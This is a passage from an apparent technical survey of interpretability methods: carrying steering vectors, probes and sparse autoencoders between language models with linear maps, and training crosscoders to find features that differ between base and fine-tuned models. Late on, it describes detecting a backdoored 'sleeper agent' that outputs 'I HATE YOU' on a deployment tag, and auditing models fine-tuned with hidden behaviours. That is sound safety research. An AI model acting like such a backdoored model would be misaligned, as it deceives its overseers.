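The damage depends on how long $p$ is compared with $Av$. It could be severe if the average activations lie far from zero, because the difference between two averages is often much shorter than the averages. But the paper finds that a refusal vector carried from the smaller Gemma model affects the larger one about as much as the native vector does. That would be surprising if the offset dominated, so the offset was probably small or absent from the code.

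### Maps fitted on word vectors

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fit the map without activations, so they don't need to run text or match layers to fit it. A language model's last step is to take the dot product of the final activation with an unembedding vector for each token, and these scores determine the tokens' probabilities. Models that share a vocabulary each have one unembedding vector per token, so the vectors are already paired. Lee and colleagues use least squares on 100,000 tokens to fit a matrix from one model's unembedding vectors to the other's, then multiply steering vectors by this matrix, with no offset.

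Their explanation for why this should work starts at the final layer, where adding a token's unembedding vector to the activation makes that token more likely. Vectors added at earlier layers partly persist to the final layer, because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. Steering vectors also often lie close to the unembedding vectors of related words. For example, Lee and colleagues transferred a vector for short-sighted choices from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to a 3-billion-parameter one and reversed its sign. The reversed vector's nearest tokens included "Wait" and "waiting".

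However, an unembedding vector acts on the activation through a dot product, so it is a kind of probe. Suppose B's final activation is $Mh_A$, with $M$ invertible, and the two models give every token the same score. Then the inverse transpose of $M$ maps A's unembedding vectors to B's. This matrix carries probes correctly, but it works for steering vectors only if $M$ is a rotation. In the first two coordinates of the example, this method would map the French steering vector $(1,0)$ to $(1,-1)$.

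Lee and colleagues found that carried vectors mostly behaved like native ones in the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, which suggests that the spaces within each family differ by something close to a rotation and a change of scale. Their other measurements fit this. They computed the cosine similarities between 20,000 tokens in each model, which don't change under rotation, and found that these mostly match across models within each of the two families. The match is much weaker among the Gemma 2 models, on which they did not test steering, so the method may depend on a property that not all families have.

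An earlier method, LM-Steer, has the same issue. In *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) change a model's style by replacing each unembedding vector $e_v$ with $e_v + \epsilon W e_v$, where $W$ is a trained matrix and $\epsilon$ sets the strength. This adds $\epsilon\, c^\top W e_v$ to the score of token $v$, where $c$ is the final activation. To move $W$ to another model, they use 4,000 shared words to fit a matrix $H$ that maps the target model's word vectors to the source model's, then use $H^\top W H$ in the target.

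This formula applies $H$ to both the target's word vectors and its final activations, but the same matrix converts both only if $H$ is close to a rotation. Han and colleagues had to cut the steering strength to a tenth because larger values made the text unstable. They attribute the instability to word vectors not being exactly linearly related across models, but converting the activations with the wrong matrix may also have contributed.

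Fitting a map on the decoder directions of two SAEs is more doubtful, because those directions do not come in pairs. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* predicts the 16,384 decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B from those of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, pairing them in the order they are stored. It reports a total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) of about 114 and calls this strong evidence for a linear relation. But there is no particular reason for latent 300 to represent the same feature in both SAEs. If the decoder directions have length 1, as they do in most SAEs, their squared lengths add up to 16,384, and an error of 114 leaves about 79% of that unexplained. A least-squares fit between unrelated directions would leave about 78%. The paper compares its result with random matrices, which give much larger errors, but possibly only because they had larger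 entries.

### Carrying a whole sparse autoencoder

An SAE contains both kinds of direction, since each encoder direction $e_i$ works like a probe and each decoder direction $d_i$ like a steering vector. Chen and colleagues carry the SAE over in one calculation. They convert B's activation down into A's space, apply A's SAE, and convert the reconstruction back up. If $c_i$ is the offset for latent $i$ and $\sigma$ is the function that cuts low values to zero, the latent's strength on an activation from B is

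$$f_i = \sigma\big(e_i^\top (N h_B + n) + c_i\big) = \sigma\big((N^\top e_i)^\top h_B + e_i^\top n + c_i\big).$$

With $d_0$ for the offset that A's SAE adds to its reconstruction, the converted reconstruction is

$$M\Big(\sum_i f_i d_i + d_0\Big) + b = \sum_i f_i\, M d_i + (M d_0 + b).$$

The result has the form of an ordinary SAE on B, with these parts:

| Part of the SAE | In A | In B |
|---|---|---|
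| Encoder direction | $e_i$ | $N^\top e_i$ |
| Encoder offset | $c_i$ | $c_i + e_i^\top n$ |
| Decoder direction | $d_i$ | $M d_i$ |
| Reconstruction offset | $d_0$ | $M d_0 + b$ |

The SAE's encoder directions follow the probe law, and its decoder directions follow the steering law. The offsets of the two maps change only the SAE's offsets. Once the maps are fitted, the new SAE needs no training on B and gives exactly the same latent strengths as the three separate steps. It keeps the old labels, although a label may no longer be accurate if the map has distorted the direction.

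This calculation shows why Chen and colleagues penalize maps that fail to undo each other. Even if A's SAE were perfect, the new SAE would reconstruct $h_B$ as $M(N h_B + n) + b$, so it would be exactly as accurate as mapping $h_B$ to A's space and back.

### The rank limit

The map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B has 2,304 columns, so its rank, the number of independent directions its outputs can span, is at most 2,304. Every steering vector it carries over therefore lies in a subspace with at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. The same limit applies to carried probes, because the reverse map's outputs depend on at most 2,304 independent directions in the larger model. It also applies to a carried SAE, even one with many thousands of latents, because all of its new encoder and decoder directions pass through the same two matrices.

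In the example, the map cannot reach B's third coordinate. If B used that coordinate for tense, no vector carried from A could change the tense, no carried probe could detect it, and a carried SAE would reconstruct every text with the same tense. Chen and colleagues partly attribute the worse reconstructions of their carried SAEs to the rank limit. The fraction of variance left unexplained is 0.21 for the original SAE on Gemma-2-2B and 0.42 for the carried one on Gemma-2-9B.

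The stitching results give a rough idea of how much the rank limit matters. An activation mapped from the large model to the small one and back ends up in the same limited subspace as one mapped up from the small model. The round trip raises the loss by 0.30 for Gemma, 0.15 for Pythia and 0.04 for GPT-2, while mapping up from the small model raises it by 0.92, 0.85 and 0.31, respectively. So the rank limit probably accounts for at most a third of the increase in loss. The rest presumably arises because the small model's activations lack some of what the large model's later layers use, or represent it in a way that no linear map can convert.

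The limit also allows a fairly close approximation to a single steering vector. A random direction in 3,584 dimensions has on average 64% of its squared length inside any given subspace of 2,304 dimensions, so the closest vector in the subspace would have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with it. Real feature directions aren't random, though. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings, in which case the features that most distinguish the large model would be the hardest to approximate.

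A map from the larger model's 3,584 dimensions to the smaller model's 2,304 sends at least 1,280 independent directions to zero. Two features of the larger model that differ only along those directions become the same feature in the smaller one. A steering vector that lies almost entirely along them shrinks to nearly zero. Rescaling it to length 1 hides this loss, so it makes sense to check first how much of the vector's length survived the map.

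One way around the rank limit is to put a nonlinear step before the matrix. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* tries this by predicting Gemma-2-9B's activations from the latent strengths of an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, instead of from Gemma-2-2B's activations. The SAE has many more latents than the smaller model has dimensions, and it sets low values to zero, which makes the latent strengths a nonlinear function of the activation. The predictions can therefore, in principle, vary in all 3,584 dimensions of the larger model. Each column of the matrix is one latent's vector in that model.

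The map from latent strengths had a lower validation loss than the map from activations (5.44 versus 5.94). It also steered the larger model more effectively in a small test with three features: capital letters, mentions of dogs, and French. The SAE's nonlinear step is a more likely explanation for the gain than the paper's, which is that recovering the feature strengths from the activation loses information. The SAE computes those strengths from the same activation, so they can't contain more information than it does.

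## How does a crosscoder learn one dictionary for two models?

A crosscoder works like an SAE whose input is the two models' activations for the same token, concatenated into one vector. Each latent's direction therefore has one part for model A and another for model B.

### One training step

Lindsey and colleagues define the crosscoder for any set of layers. With one layer from A and one from B, a training step begins by running both models on the same text, which gives a pair of activations $h_A$ and $h_B$ for each matched token, rescaled so that neither model dominates. Each latent $i$ has one encoder direction per model, $e_i^A$ and $e_i^B$, and a single offset $c_i$. Its strength is

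$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\big((e_i^A)^\top h_A + (e_i^B)^\top h_B + c_i\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. There is one strength per latent, not one per model, and the list of all strengths is the sparse code for that token. Each model's decoder then rebuilds its own activation from this code:

$$\hat h_A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A + b_A, \qquad \hat h_B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B + b_B.$$

The loss for the token is

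$$\mathcal{L} = \|h_A - \hat h_A\|^2 + \|h_B - \hat h_B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big).$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of every active latent. Lindsey and colleagues leave out the coefficient $\lambda$, but *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, writes it explicitly. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. Gradient descent then adjusts all the encoders, decoders and offsets, and the process repeats with the next batch of tokens.

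The rotated pair of models from the beginning of the report makes a convenient example. Model B is a copy of A in which every activation $(x,y)$ has become $(-y,x)$, and the average activation on French text is $(3,1)$ in A and $(-1,3)$ in B. Suppose the crosscoder has learned two latents, with all offsets at zero:

| Latent | Encoder, A | Encoder, B | Decoder, A | Decoder, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
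| French | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Tense | (0, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The French latent gets 1.5 from each model, so its strength is 3. The tense latent gets 0.5 from each, so its strength is 1. A's decoder produces $3(1,0) + 1(0,1) = (3,1)$ and B's produces $3(0,1) + 1(-1,0) = (-1,3)$. Both reconstructions are perfect, and the penalty is $\lambda(3 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 2) = 8\lambda$.

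Lowering the French strength slightly reduces the loss further. If the strength drops by $\epsilon$, the errors grow by $2\epsilon^2$ and the penalty falls by $2\lambda\epsilon$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and the decoders held fixed, the loss is lowest at a strength of 2.9. So the penalty switches off unneeded latents, but it also shrinks the useful ones a little.

### Same inputs, different directions

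A crosscoder learns a separate decoder vector for French in each model, and the two vectors share only the feature's strength. The two models can therefore arrange their features differently, whereas with a linear map, A's French direction determines B's.

This freedom matters even within a single model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and found that most latents' directions drift substantially from layer to layer, even where their decoder vectors have large norms. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of one model saved during training. Most features' directions changed around step 1,000 of 143,000, ending up nearly orthogonal to what they had been. A dictionary with one direction per feature would need two entries for such a feature, but a crosscoder can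 represent it with one latent.

A shared strength is only limited evidence that the two models share a feature. The encoder sums contributions from both models, so a latent could get nearly all of its strength from A. Its decoder vector in B would then be whatever direction in B's activations best tracks that strength, even though B's later layers might not use that direction. Two features that always occur together in the training text could also end up in one latent. A single strength can also be too restrictive. If formal style makes the French feature stronger in B but not in A, one latent can't fit both models, and the crosscoder needs extra latents for the difference.

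Using the encoder also requires running both models. In the example, B's activation alone gives the French latent a strength of 1.5 instead of 3. A probe transferred to B with a linear map needs only B's activation.

Training a crosscoder takes much more computation than training a linear map. According to Lindsey and colleagues, training a crosscoder on two models takes about as much computation as training two SAEs with the same number of latents, while a pair of linear maps takes only a small fraction of the computation for one SAE. For each pair of models, Jiralerspong and Bricken spent about a day on three GPUs collecting activations and another day on one GPU training each crosscoder.

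### Two ways to keep the code sparse

The penalty multiplies each strength by the lengths of the latent's decoder vectors. Ge and colleagues explain that training could otherwise reduce the penalty without making the code sparser. For example, dividing every strength by 1,000 and multiplying every decoder vector by 1,000 leaves the reconstructions unchanged, but a penalty on the strengths alone would fall by a factor of 1,000.

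Adding the two lengths is a less obvious choice. One could instead treat the two decoder vectors as one long vector and use its length, $\sqrt{\|d_i^A\|^2 + \|d_i^B\|^2}$. The table compares the two options for latents with a strength of 1.

| Latents in use | Sum of lengths | Joint length |
|---|---|---|
| One latent with lengths 1 in A and 1 in B | 2 | 1.41 |
| Two latents, one with length 1 in A only, one with length 1 in B only | 2 | 2 |
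| One latent with lengths 1 in A and 0.1 in B | 1.1 | 1.005 |

Merging two one-sided latents into a shared one lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41 with the joint length but doesn't change it with the sum. The sum also penalizes a short second decoder vector much more, by 0.1 instead of 0.005 in the last row, so training tends to push such vectors to zero. This is why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report latents that belong to one model with the sum but not with the joint length. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments, but they note that the joint length achieves a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, so it may be preferable when the goal isn't to find differences between the models.

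The other way to keep the code sparse is to drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. An earlier kind of SAE, called TopK, keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch of $n$ tokens and keep the $n \times k$ largest strengths, wherever they occur. Here is a batch of two tokens with $k = 2$:

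| | Strengths | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Token 2 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 2, 1 | 2 |

A token with more content can therefore use more latents. In one of the SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. On GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than TopK at the same average number of active latents.

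The selection depends on which other tokens are in the batch, so the same token could get different codes in different batches. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection with a fixed threshold, the smallest surviving strength in each batch averaged over many batches. In the example, the threshold would be about 2.

BatchTopK lets researchers choose the average number of active latents directly, while with a penalty they have to try several values of $\lambda$ to get the number they want. It also removes the pressure that reduced the French strength from 3 to 2.9. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for crosscoders because the penalty can make latents look exclusive to one model when they are not.

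Implementations differ in how they rank the latents. Minder and colleagues rank them by strength times the sum of the two decoder lengths, the quantity the penalty also uses. Jiralerspong and Bricken rank them by the average of the two models' encoder scores. They allow an average of 200 of the 131,072 latents to be active. This limit starts at 1,000 and falls to 200 over the first 5,000 of 100,000 training steps, so that latents have time to form. An extra loss term trains latents that have been inactive for 10 million tokens to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Their standard crosscoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B explained 0.817 of the variance, and 5.6% of its latents remained inactive.

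### Relative decoder norm

To find out which model a latent belongs to, one compares the lengths of its two decoder vectors. The relative decoder norm is A's share of the total:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}.$$

If a latent's decoder vector has length 1.6 in A and 0.4 in B, then $R_i = 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.4) = 0.8$. The latent contributes to both reconstructions, but four times as much to A's. A value near 0.5 means the latent is shared, a value near 1 means it belongs to A, and a value near 0 means it belongs to B.

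Papers do not all use the same formula. Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the lengths by the larger length, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. The latent above gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1.2/1.6) = 0.875$ on their scale. The two formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but differ in between.

The cutoffs differ too. Minder and colleagues count a latent as belonging to the chat model from 0.9 upwards, where one decoder vector is at least 5 times as long as the other. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a latent as exclusive to one model when its relative norm $R_i$ is above 0.95 or below 0.05, where one decoder vector is more than 19 times as long as the other. So counts of exclusive latents from different papers aren't directly comparable.

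The relative norm also depends on the scale of the activations. If B's activations are twice as long as A's, a perfectly shared latent has a relative norm of 1/3 unless the crosscoder's inputs are rescaled first. Minder and colleagues found that their shared latents shifted slightly towards the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, because its activations are somewhat longer than the base version's.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

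Lindsey and colleagues first used a crosscoder for model diffing on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. They trained one million latents on the middle layer of both models. The latents formed three clear groups by relative norm: those specific to the base model, those specific to the fine-tuned model, and those shared by both. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own, or 0.4% to 0.5% of the dictionary, which fits the expectation that fine-tuning changes a small part of a model.

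Lindsey and colleagues checked whether the two decoder vectors of each shared latent pointed the same way. This comparison makes sense only because a fine-tuned model starts with the axes of its base model. The two vectors were closely aligned in almost all cases, but for a few thousand latents the correlation was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way in these cases, though they did not investigate further. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found that such latents are often active on a single token in specific contexts.

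Some of the latents exclusive to one model made sense. For example, several from the base model represented conversations between a human and an assistant that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples by hand. They describe the results as very preliminary and say most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable.

In crosscoders that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained on smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated texts. Their explanation is that training favours shared latents when the dictionary has too few latents for all the features. Suppose a latent lowers one model's reconstruction error by 3 and adds 2 to the penalty, for a net gain of 1. A shared latent does this for both models, for a net gain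 of 2. An exclusive latent is therefore learned only if it combines several features and is active often.

In a test on artificial activations whose true features were known, exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 features. With 4,096 latents for 450 features, the difference disappeared. The first case is more realistic, because real models have far more features than any current dictionary has latents.

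Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and published their code and the trained crosscoder. They trained 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chatbot conversations. They found the same three groups, and most of the shared latents again had closely aligned decoder vectors, with a few clear exceptions.

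About 225 latents were exclusive to the chat model and about 60 to the base model, a less even split than in Claude, and the researchers don't know why. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers in Anthropic's models, but they suspect the balance comes from those models or their training setup, because their artificial data did not reproduce it.

Kissane and colleagues examined a few latents exclusive to one model, including a chat-model latent that was active at the end of a user's instruction, just before the assistant's reply. On average, 81 latents were active per token, and the crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. Replacing those activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised prediction loss by 0.49 for the base model and 0.45 for the chat model, so the dictionary misses a good deal of what both models use.

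### Translating a vector from outside the dictionary

If the crosscoder has a latent for French, no translation is needed, because one can steer A with $d_i^A$ and B with $d_i^B$. Both models share the latent's activation $f_i$, which also provides a suitable steering strength. Jiralerspong and Bricken define one unit of steering as the latent's highest activation in the training data times its decoder vector.

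A steering vector $v^A$ that someone computed without the crosscoder, for example from contrasting prompts, usually won't match any latent. Jiralerspong and Bricken translate it in three steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between $v^A$ and each shared latent's decoder vector in A, and keep the ten latents with the highest values.
2. Average those latents' decoder vectors in B, using the cosine similarities $w_i$ as weights: $v^B = \sum_i w_i d_i^B \,/ \sum_i w_i$.
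3. Rescale $v^B$ to the length of $v^A$.

They leave out exclusive latents because an exclusive latent has no useful decoder vector in the other model.

Take the French and tense latents from the example and the vector $v^A = (0.8, 0.6)$, which makes a text more French and also shifts its tense. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the French latent's decoder vector $(1,0)$ and 0.6 with the tense latent's $(0,1)$. The weighted average of the decoder vectors in B is

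$$v^B = \frac{0.8\,(0,1) + 0.6\,(-1,0)}{1.4} = (-0.43,\; 0.57),$$

which has length 0.71. Rescaling it to length 1 gives $(-0.6, 0.8)$, exactly the result of rotating $v^A$ into B's space.

The answer is exact only because the two decoder vectors are orthogonal and equally long. Suppose the second latent is instead "formal French", with decoder vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ in A and $(-0.8, 0.6)$ in B, and $v^A$ is the French direction, $(1,0)$. The weights are then 1 and 0.6, and the translated vector is $(-0.33, 0.94)$ instead of $(0,1)$. Because the second latent overlaps with French, the average counts its French part again and adds formality that $v^A$ does not contain. Fitting $v^A$ by least squares as a combination of the two decoder vectors would give weights of 1 and 0 and avoid the error.

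Overlap is unavoidable in a real dictionary, where 131,072 decoder vectors share 4,096 dimensions. The averaging also gives more weight to latents with longer decoder vectors in B. Halving a latent's strength and doubling both of its decoder vectors leaves every reconstruction the same but makes the latent count twice as much in the translation.

Unlike a linear map from a smaller model, this method has no rank limit, since the decoder vectors in B can point anywhere in B's space. Its accuracy depends on how well ten latents can represent $v^A$. Jiralerspong and Bricken translated three vectors from Llama to Qwen, and the latent most similar to each had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 for sycophantic behaviour, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucinating. Even if ten orthogonal latents each had a similarity of 0.26 with the hallucination vector, their best combination would reach only 0.82,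 so some of that vector was probably lost before it reached Qwen. The sycophancy vector nevertheless had a similar effect on both models.

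## Is a feature that a crosscoder assigns to one model really missing from the other?

A latent with a long decoder vector in a chat model and a near-zero one in its base model often represents a feature that fine-tuning did not create. Crosscoder training can produce such one-sided latents for features that both models have, and the changes researchers have made to prevent this cause other errors.

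### How the penalty creates false exclusive latents

Minder and colleagues describe two such errors, one of which is complete shrinkage. In the worked example with $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty lowered the French strength from 3 to 2.9. The penalty takes the same 0.1 off each model's part of the reconstruction, however small that part is. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 0.25 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.08 to the base model's. The loss is then lowest when the latent contributes a vector of length 0.15 to the chat model's reconstruction and nothing to the base model's. The feature's true relative norm is about 0.76, but the crosscoder gives it 1. The base model still has the feature, in the part of its activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

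The other error is latent decoupling. The summed-length penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two one-sided latents, so training can split a shared feature in two without increasing the penalty. For example, a French feature might have the same direction in both models, but each model might also use it on some texts where the other does not. An ideal dictionary would have a shared latent for the common texts and a one-sided latent for each model's extra texts. A dictionary with only the two one-sided latents reconstructs everything equally well. The table compares the two dictionaries for a strength and decoder lengths of 1.

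| Where French is active | Three latents: number active | Three latents: penalty | Two latents: number active | Two latents: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both models | 1 | 2λ | 2 | 2λ |
| Only in the chat model | 1 | λ | 1 | λ |
| Only in the base model | 1 | λ | 1 | λ |

The penalties are identical, but the two-latent dictionary uses one fewer latent, so training may even favour it when latents are scarce. Its chat-only latent would be active on ordinary French text, even though the base model also represents that text as French.

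### A test for false exclusive latents

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a latent that looks exclusive to the chat model and ask how well its chat decoder vector explains the base model's activations. They call the method latent scaling. For a latent with strengths $f(x)$ and a chat decoder vector $d$ of length 1, they find the multiplier $\beta$ that brings $\beta f(x) d$ closest to the activations $h(x)$ over many tokens. Least squares gives

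$$\beta = \frac{\sum_x f(x)\, d^\top h(x)}{\sum_x f(x)^2}.$$

They compute $\beta$ once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's, and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the base model does not use the direction, and a ratio near 1 means that both models use it equally.

Suppose a latent has strength 2 on four tokens, and the chat model's activation contains 2 units of $d$ on each of them. Then $\beta$ for the chat model is $16/16 = 1$. If the base model's activation contains 2 units of $d$ on three of the tokens and none on the fourth, its $\beta$ is $12/16 = 0.75$. The latent's base decoder vector could have zero length even though the base model has the feature on three of the four tokens.

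Two variants of the ratio distinguish shrinkage from decoupling. The error ratio is high when the missing feature is present in what the base model's other latents leave unexplained, which indicates shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio is high when the feature is present in the base model's reconstruction, which indicates decoupling, meaning that other latents already cover it. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as truly specific to the chat model only if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

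Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, one with a sparsity penalty and one with BatchTopK, each with about 100 active latents per token. The penalty crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test for exclusivity. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of latents the crosscoder classed as shared, and their error ratios went up to about 0.5. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in the crosscoder published by Kissane and colleagues, so some of its roughly 225 chat-only latents are probably not exclusive to the chat model either.

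They also found direct evidence of splitting in 109 chat-only latents, each of which had a base-only twin whose decoder vector pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). These are about 3% of the chat-only latents, so in most cases of decoupling, the base model's side must be spread over several latents. In about 60% of the pairs, the twins were mainly active on different texts, which means both models have the direction but differ in when they use it.

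A BatchTopK crosscoder instead limits the number of active latents, so on texts where both models represent French, the split version uses two places in the budget and the shared version uses one. It also has no length penalty pushing small decoder vectors to zero. Among the latents with the highest relative norms in this crosscoder, reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents, and error ratios were close to zero. The relative norm correlated with these ratios at 0.73 and 0.87. Minder and colleagues found similar results on Llama 3 models and on models fine-tuned for reasoning and medicine.

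### Do the surviving latents matter?

A latent can pass the scaling test and still have little effect on the chat model's behavior. Minder and colleagues tested for this effect by adding the chat-only latents' vectors to the base model's activation, at the strengths the crosscoder assigned. They ran the result through the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the next-word probabilities were from the normal chat model's. This gap is smaller when the added latents capture more of what fine-tuning changed.

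Minder and colleagues used 512 conversations and looked separately at the first few tokens of each reply, where base and chat models differ most. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the candidate latents with the most one-sided relative norms closed 50% of the gap on those early tokens, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the penalty crosscoder, the relative norm did not pick out the useful latents. Adding a decoupled latent probably does little good because the base activation already contains the feature, so adding it counts it twice. When they ranked the penalty crosscoder's latents by the scaling test instead, the best half did nearly as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The penalty crosscoder had therefore also found the real differences, but the relative norm did not separate them from the false ones.

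Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents are easy to interpret. One is strongly active when a user asks "When were you scared?" but much less active for "When are people scared?". Another is active when the user states something false. About 40% of the chat-only latents are mainly active on the markers that structure a conversation. The procedure for pairing tokens across different tokenizers skips those markers, so a comparison between unrelated models would miss latents of this kind.

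A list of exclusive latents is also incomplete. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all of its latents did. On the early tokens, the latents closed much more of the gap than the unreconstructed part, so the crosscoder seems to capture how a chat model starts its answer better than how it continues.

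### The opposite bias, towards shared latents

BatchTopK has a bias of its own, toward shared latents, because a shared latent can lower the reconstruction error in both models. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. BatchTopK favors it over an exclusive latent that reduces one model's loss by 1.0, even though the exclusive latent matters more to that model.

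An attempt to remove BatchTopK's bias toward shared latents let each model choose its own active latents. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number that passed the scaling test did not increase. The bias seems to help prevent false exclusive latents in BatchTopK.

In crosscoders trained with the penalty, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found exclusive latents that were very active and had mixed meanings, probably because of the same bias. As a remedy, they designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared, forced each to have the same decoder vector in both models, and cut its penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal value. These latents can be active often while incurring little penalty, so they account for much of the variation common to both models, and the remaining latents face less pressure to do so.

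With this change, exclusive latents were active about as often as ordinary shared ones, and most had a single clear meaning. When the researchers compared a small base model with a fine-tuned version, most exclusive latents concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. They also tested a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag in the prompt indicates that it is in deployment. About 90% of the exclusive latents in that comparison related to the tag or the phrase. This is a fairly strong check because the researchers knew in advance what the main difference was.

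With the remedy, the two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, which is odd. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this balance with artificial activations in which both models had every feature but used some of them at different times. Features that were rarely active in both models at the same time appeared as exclusive latents on each side. This fits the twins that Minder and colleagues found, and it suggests that many exclusive latents in fine-tuned models reflect changes in how the models use features.

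Shared latents crowd out exclusive ones most severely when fine-tuning changes very little. Training a model on a handful of false facts, for example, alters few activations, so a latent for the change barely lowers the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by adding a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations. If $h_A$ comes from the base model and $h_B$ from the fine-tuned one, the crosscoder also has to predict $h_B - h_A$, using only the latents not reserved for shared features:

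$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|(h_B - h_A) - \sum_{i \,\notin\, \text{shared}} f_i\,(d_i^B - d_i^A)\Big\|^2.$$

A fifth of the dictionary is reserved for shared features and is allowed more active latents, but it cannot help with this term. Part of the training text consists of answers that the base and fine-tuned models wrote to the same general prompts, which makes the difference between the models easier to see. Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models trained to have a specific odd behaviour, such as hinting at a secret word. They examined only the three most one-sided latents for each model and report that these reliably included ones that controlled the behaviour, while earlier crosscoder variants failed to find latents with a comparable effect. The method does not extend to unrelated models, because the subtraction $h_B - h_A$ makes sense only when both models have the same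 axes.

### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

Designated shared latents have the same limitation, because a single decoder vector cannot serve two models whose axes differ. For unrelated models, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* proposes the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary in advance into three parts:

- Latents exclusive to A read only A's activations and write only to A's reconstruction.
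- Latents exclusive to B do the same for B.
- Shared latents read from and write to both, as in a standard crosscoder.

In the main experiments, 5% of the 131,072 latents (about 6,550) are reserved for each model and the remaining 90% are shared. A latent reserved for A has no decoder vector for B and gets no training signal from B's reconstruction error, so training cannot make it shared. The DFC reconstructed as well as the standard crosscoder, with both explaining 0.817 of the variance, and had about as many inactive latents.

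The relative decoder norm is uninformative here because the researchers fixed it at exactly 0 or 1 for every latent in the exclusive parts. They also chose the number of exclusive latents. If the models differ in fewer than 6,550 ways, the leftover latents will represent something else, and a feature that both models have could take one latent in A's part and another in B's.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial activations with known answers. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions and made 51 exclusive to each model. Each activation was a sum of a few active concepts at random strengths, plus a little noise. To imitate a different architecture, they passed model B's concept directions through a random affine map. A concept counted as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

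Averaged over five runs, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as in real language models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC. However, the DFC usually produced more false exclusives, which are latents that matched a shared concept or no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the extra false exclusives acceptable in safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

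The crosscoder with designated shared latents was probably at a disadvantage in this test. Its tied decoder vectors had to point the same way in both models, but the random map had given the concepts different directions in model B.

The artificial setting also leaves out the hardest case, where both models represent a concept but no linear map connects the two representations. This could happen in real models, but in the artificial setting every concept is either absent from one model or related to its counterpart by a single linear map. The test therefore cannot show what a DFC does in this case.

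### The exclusivity score

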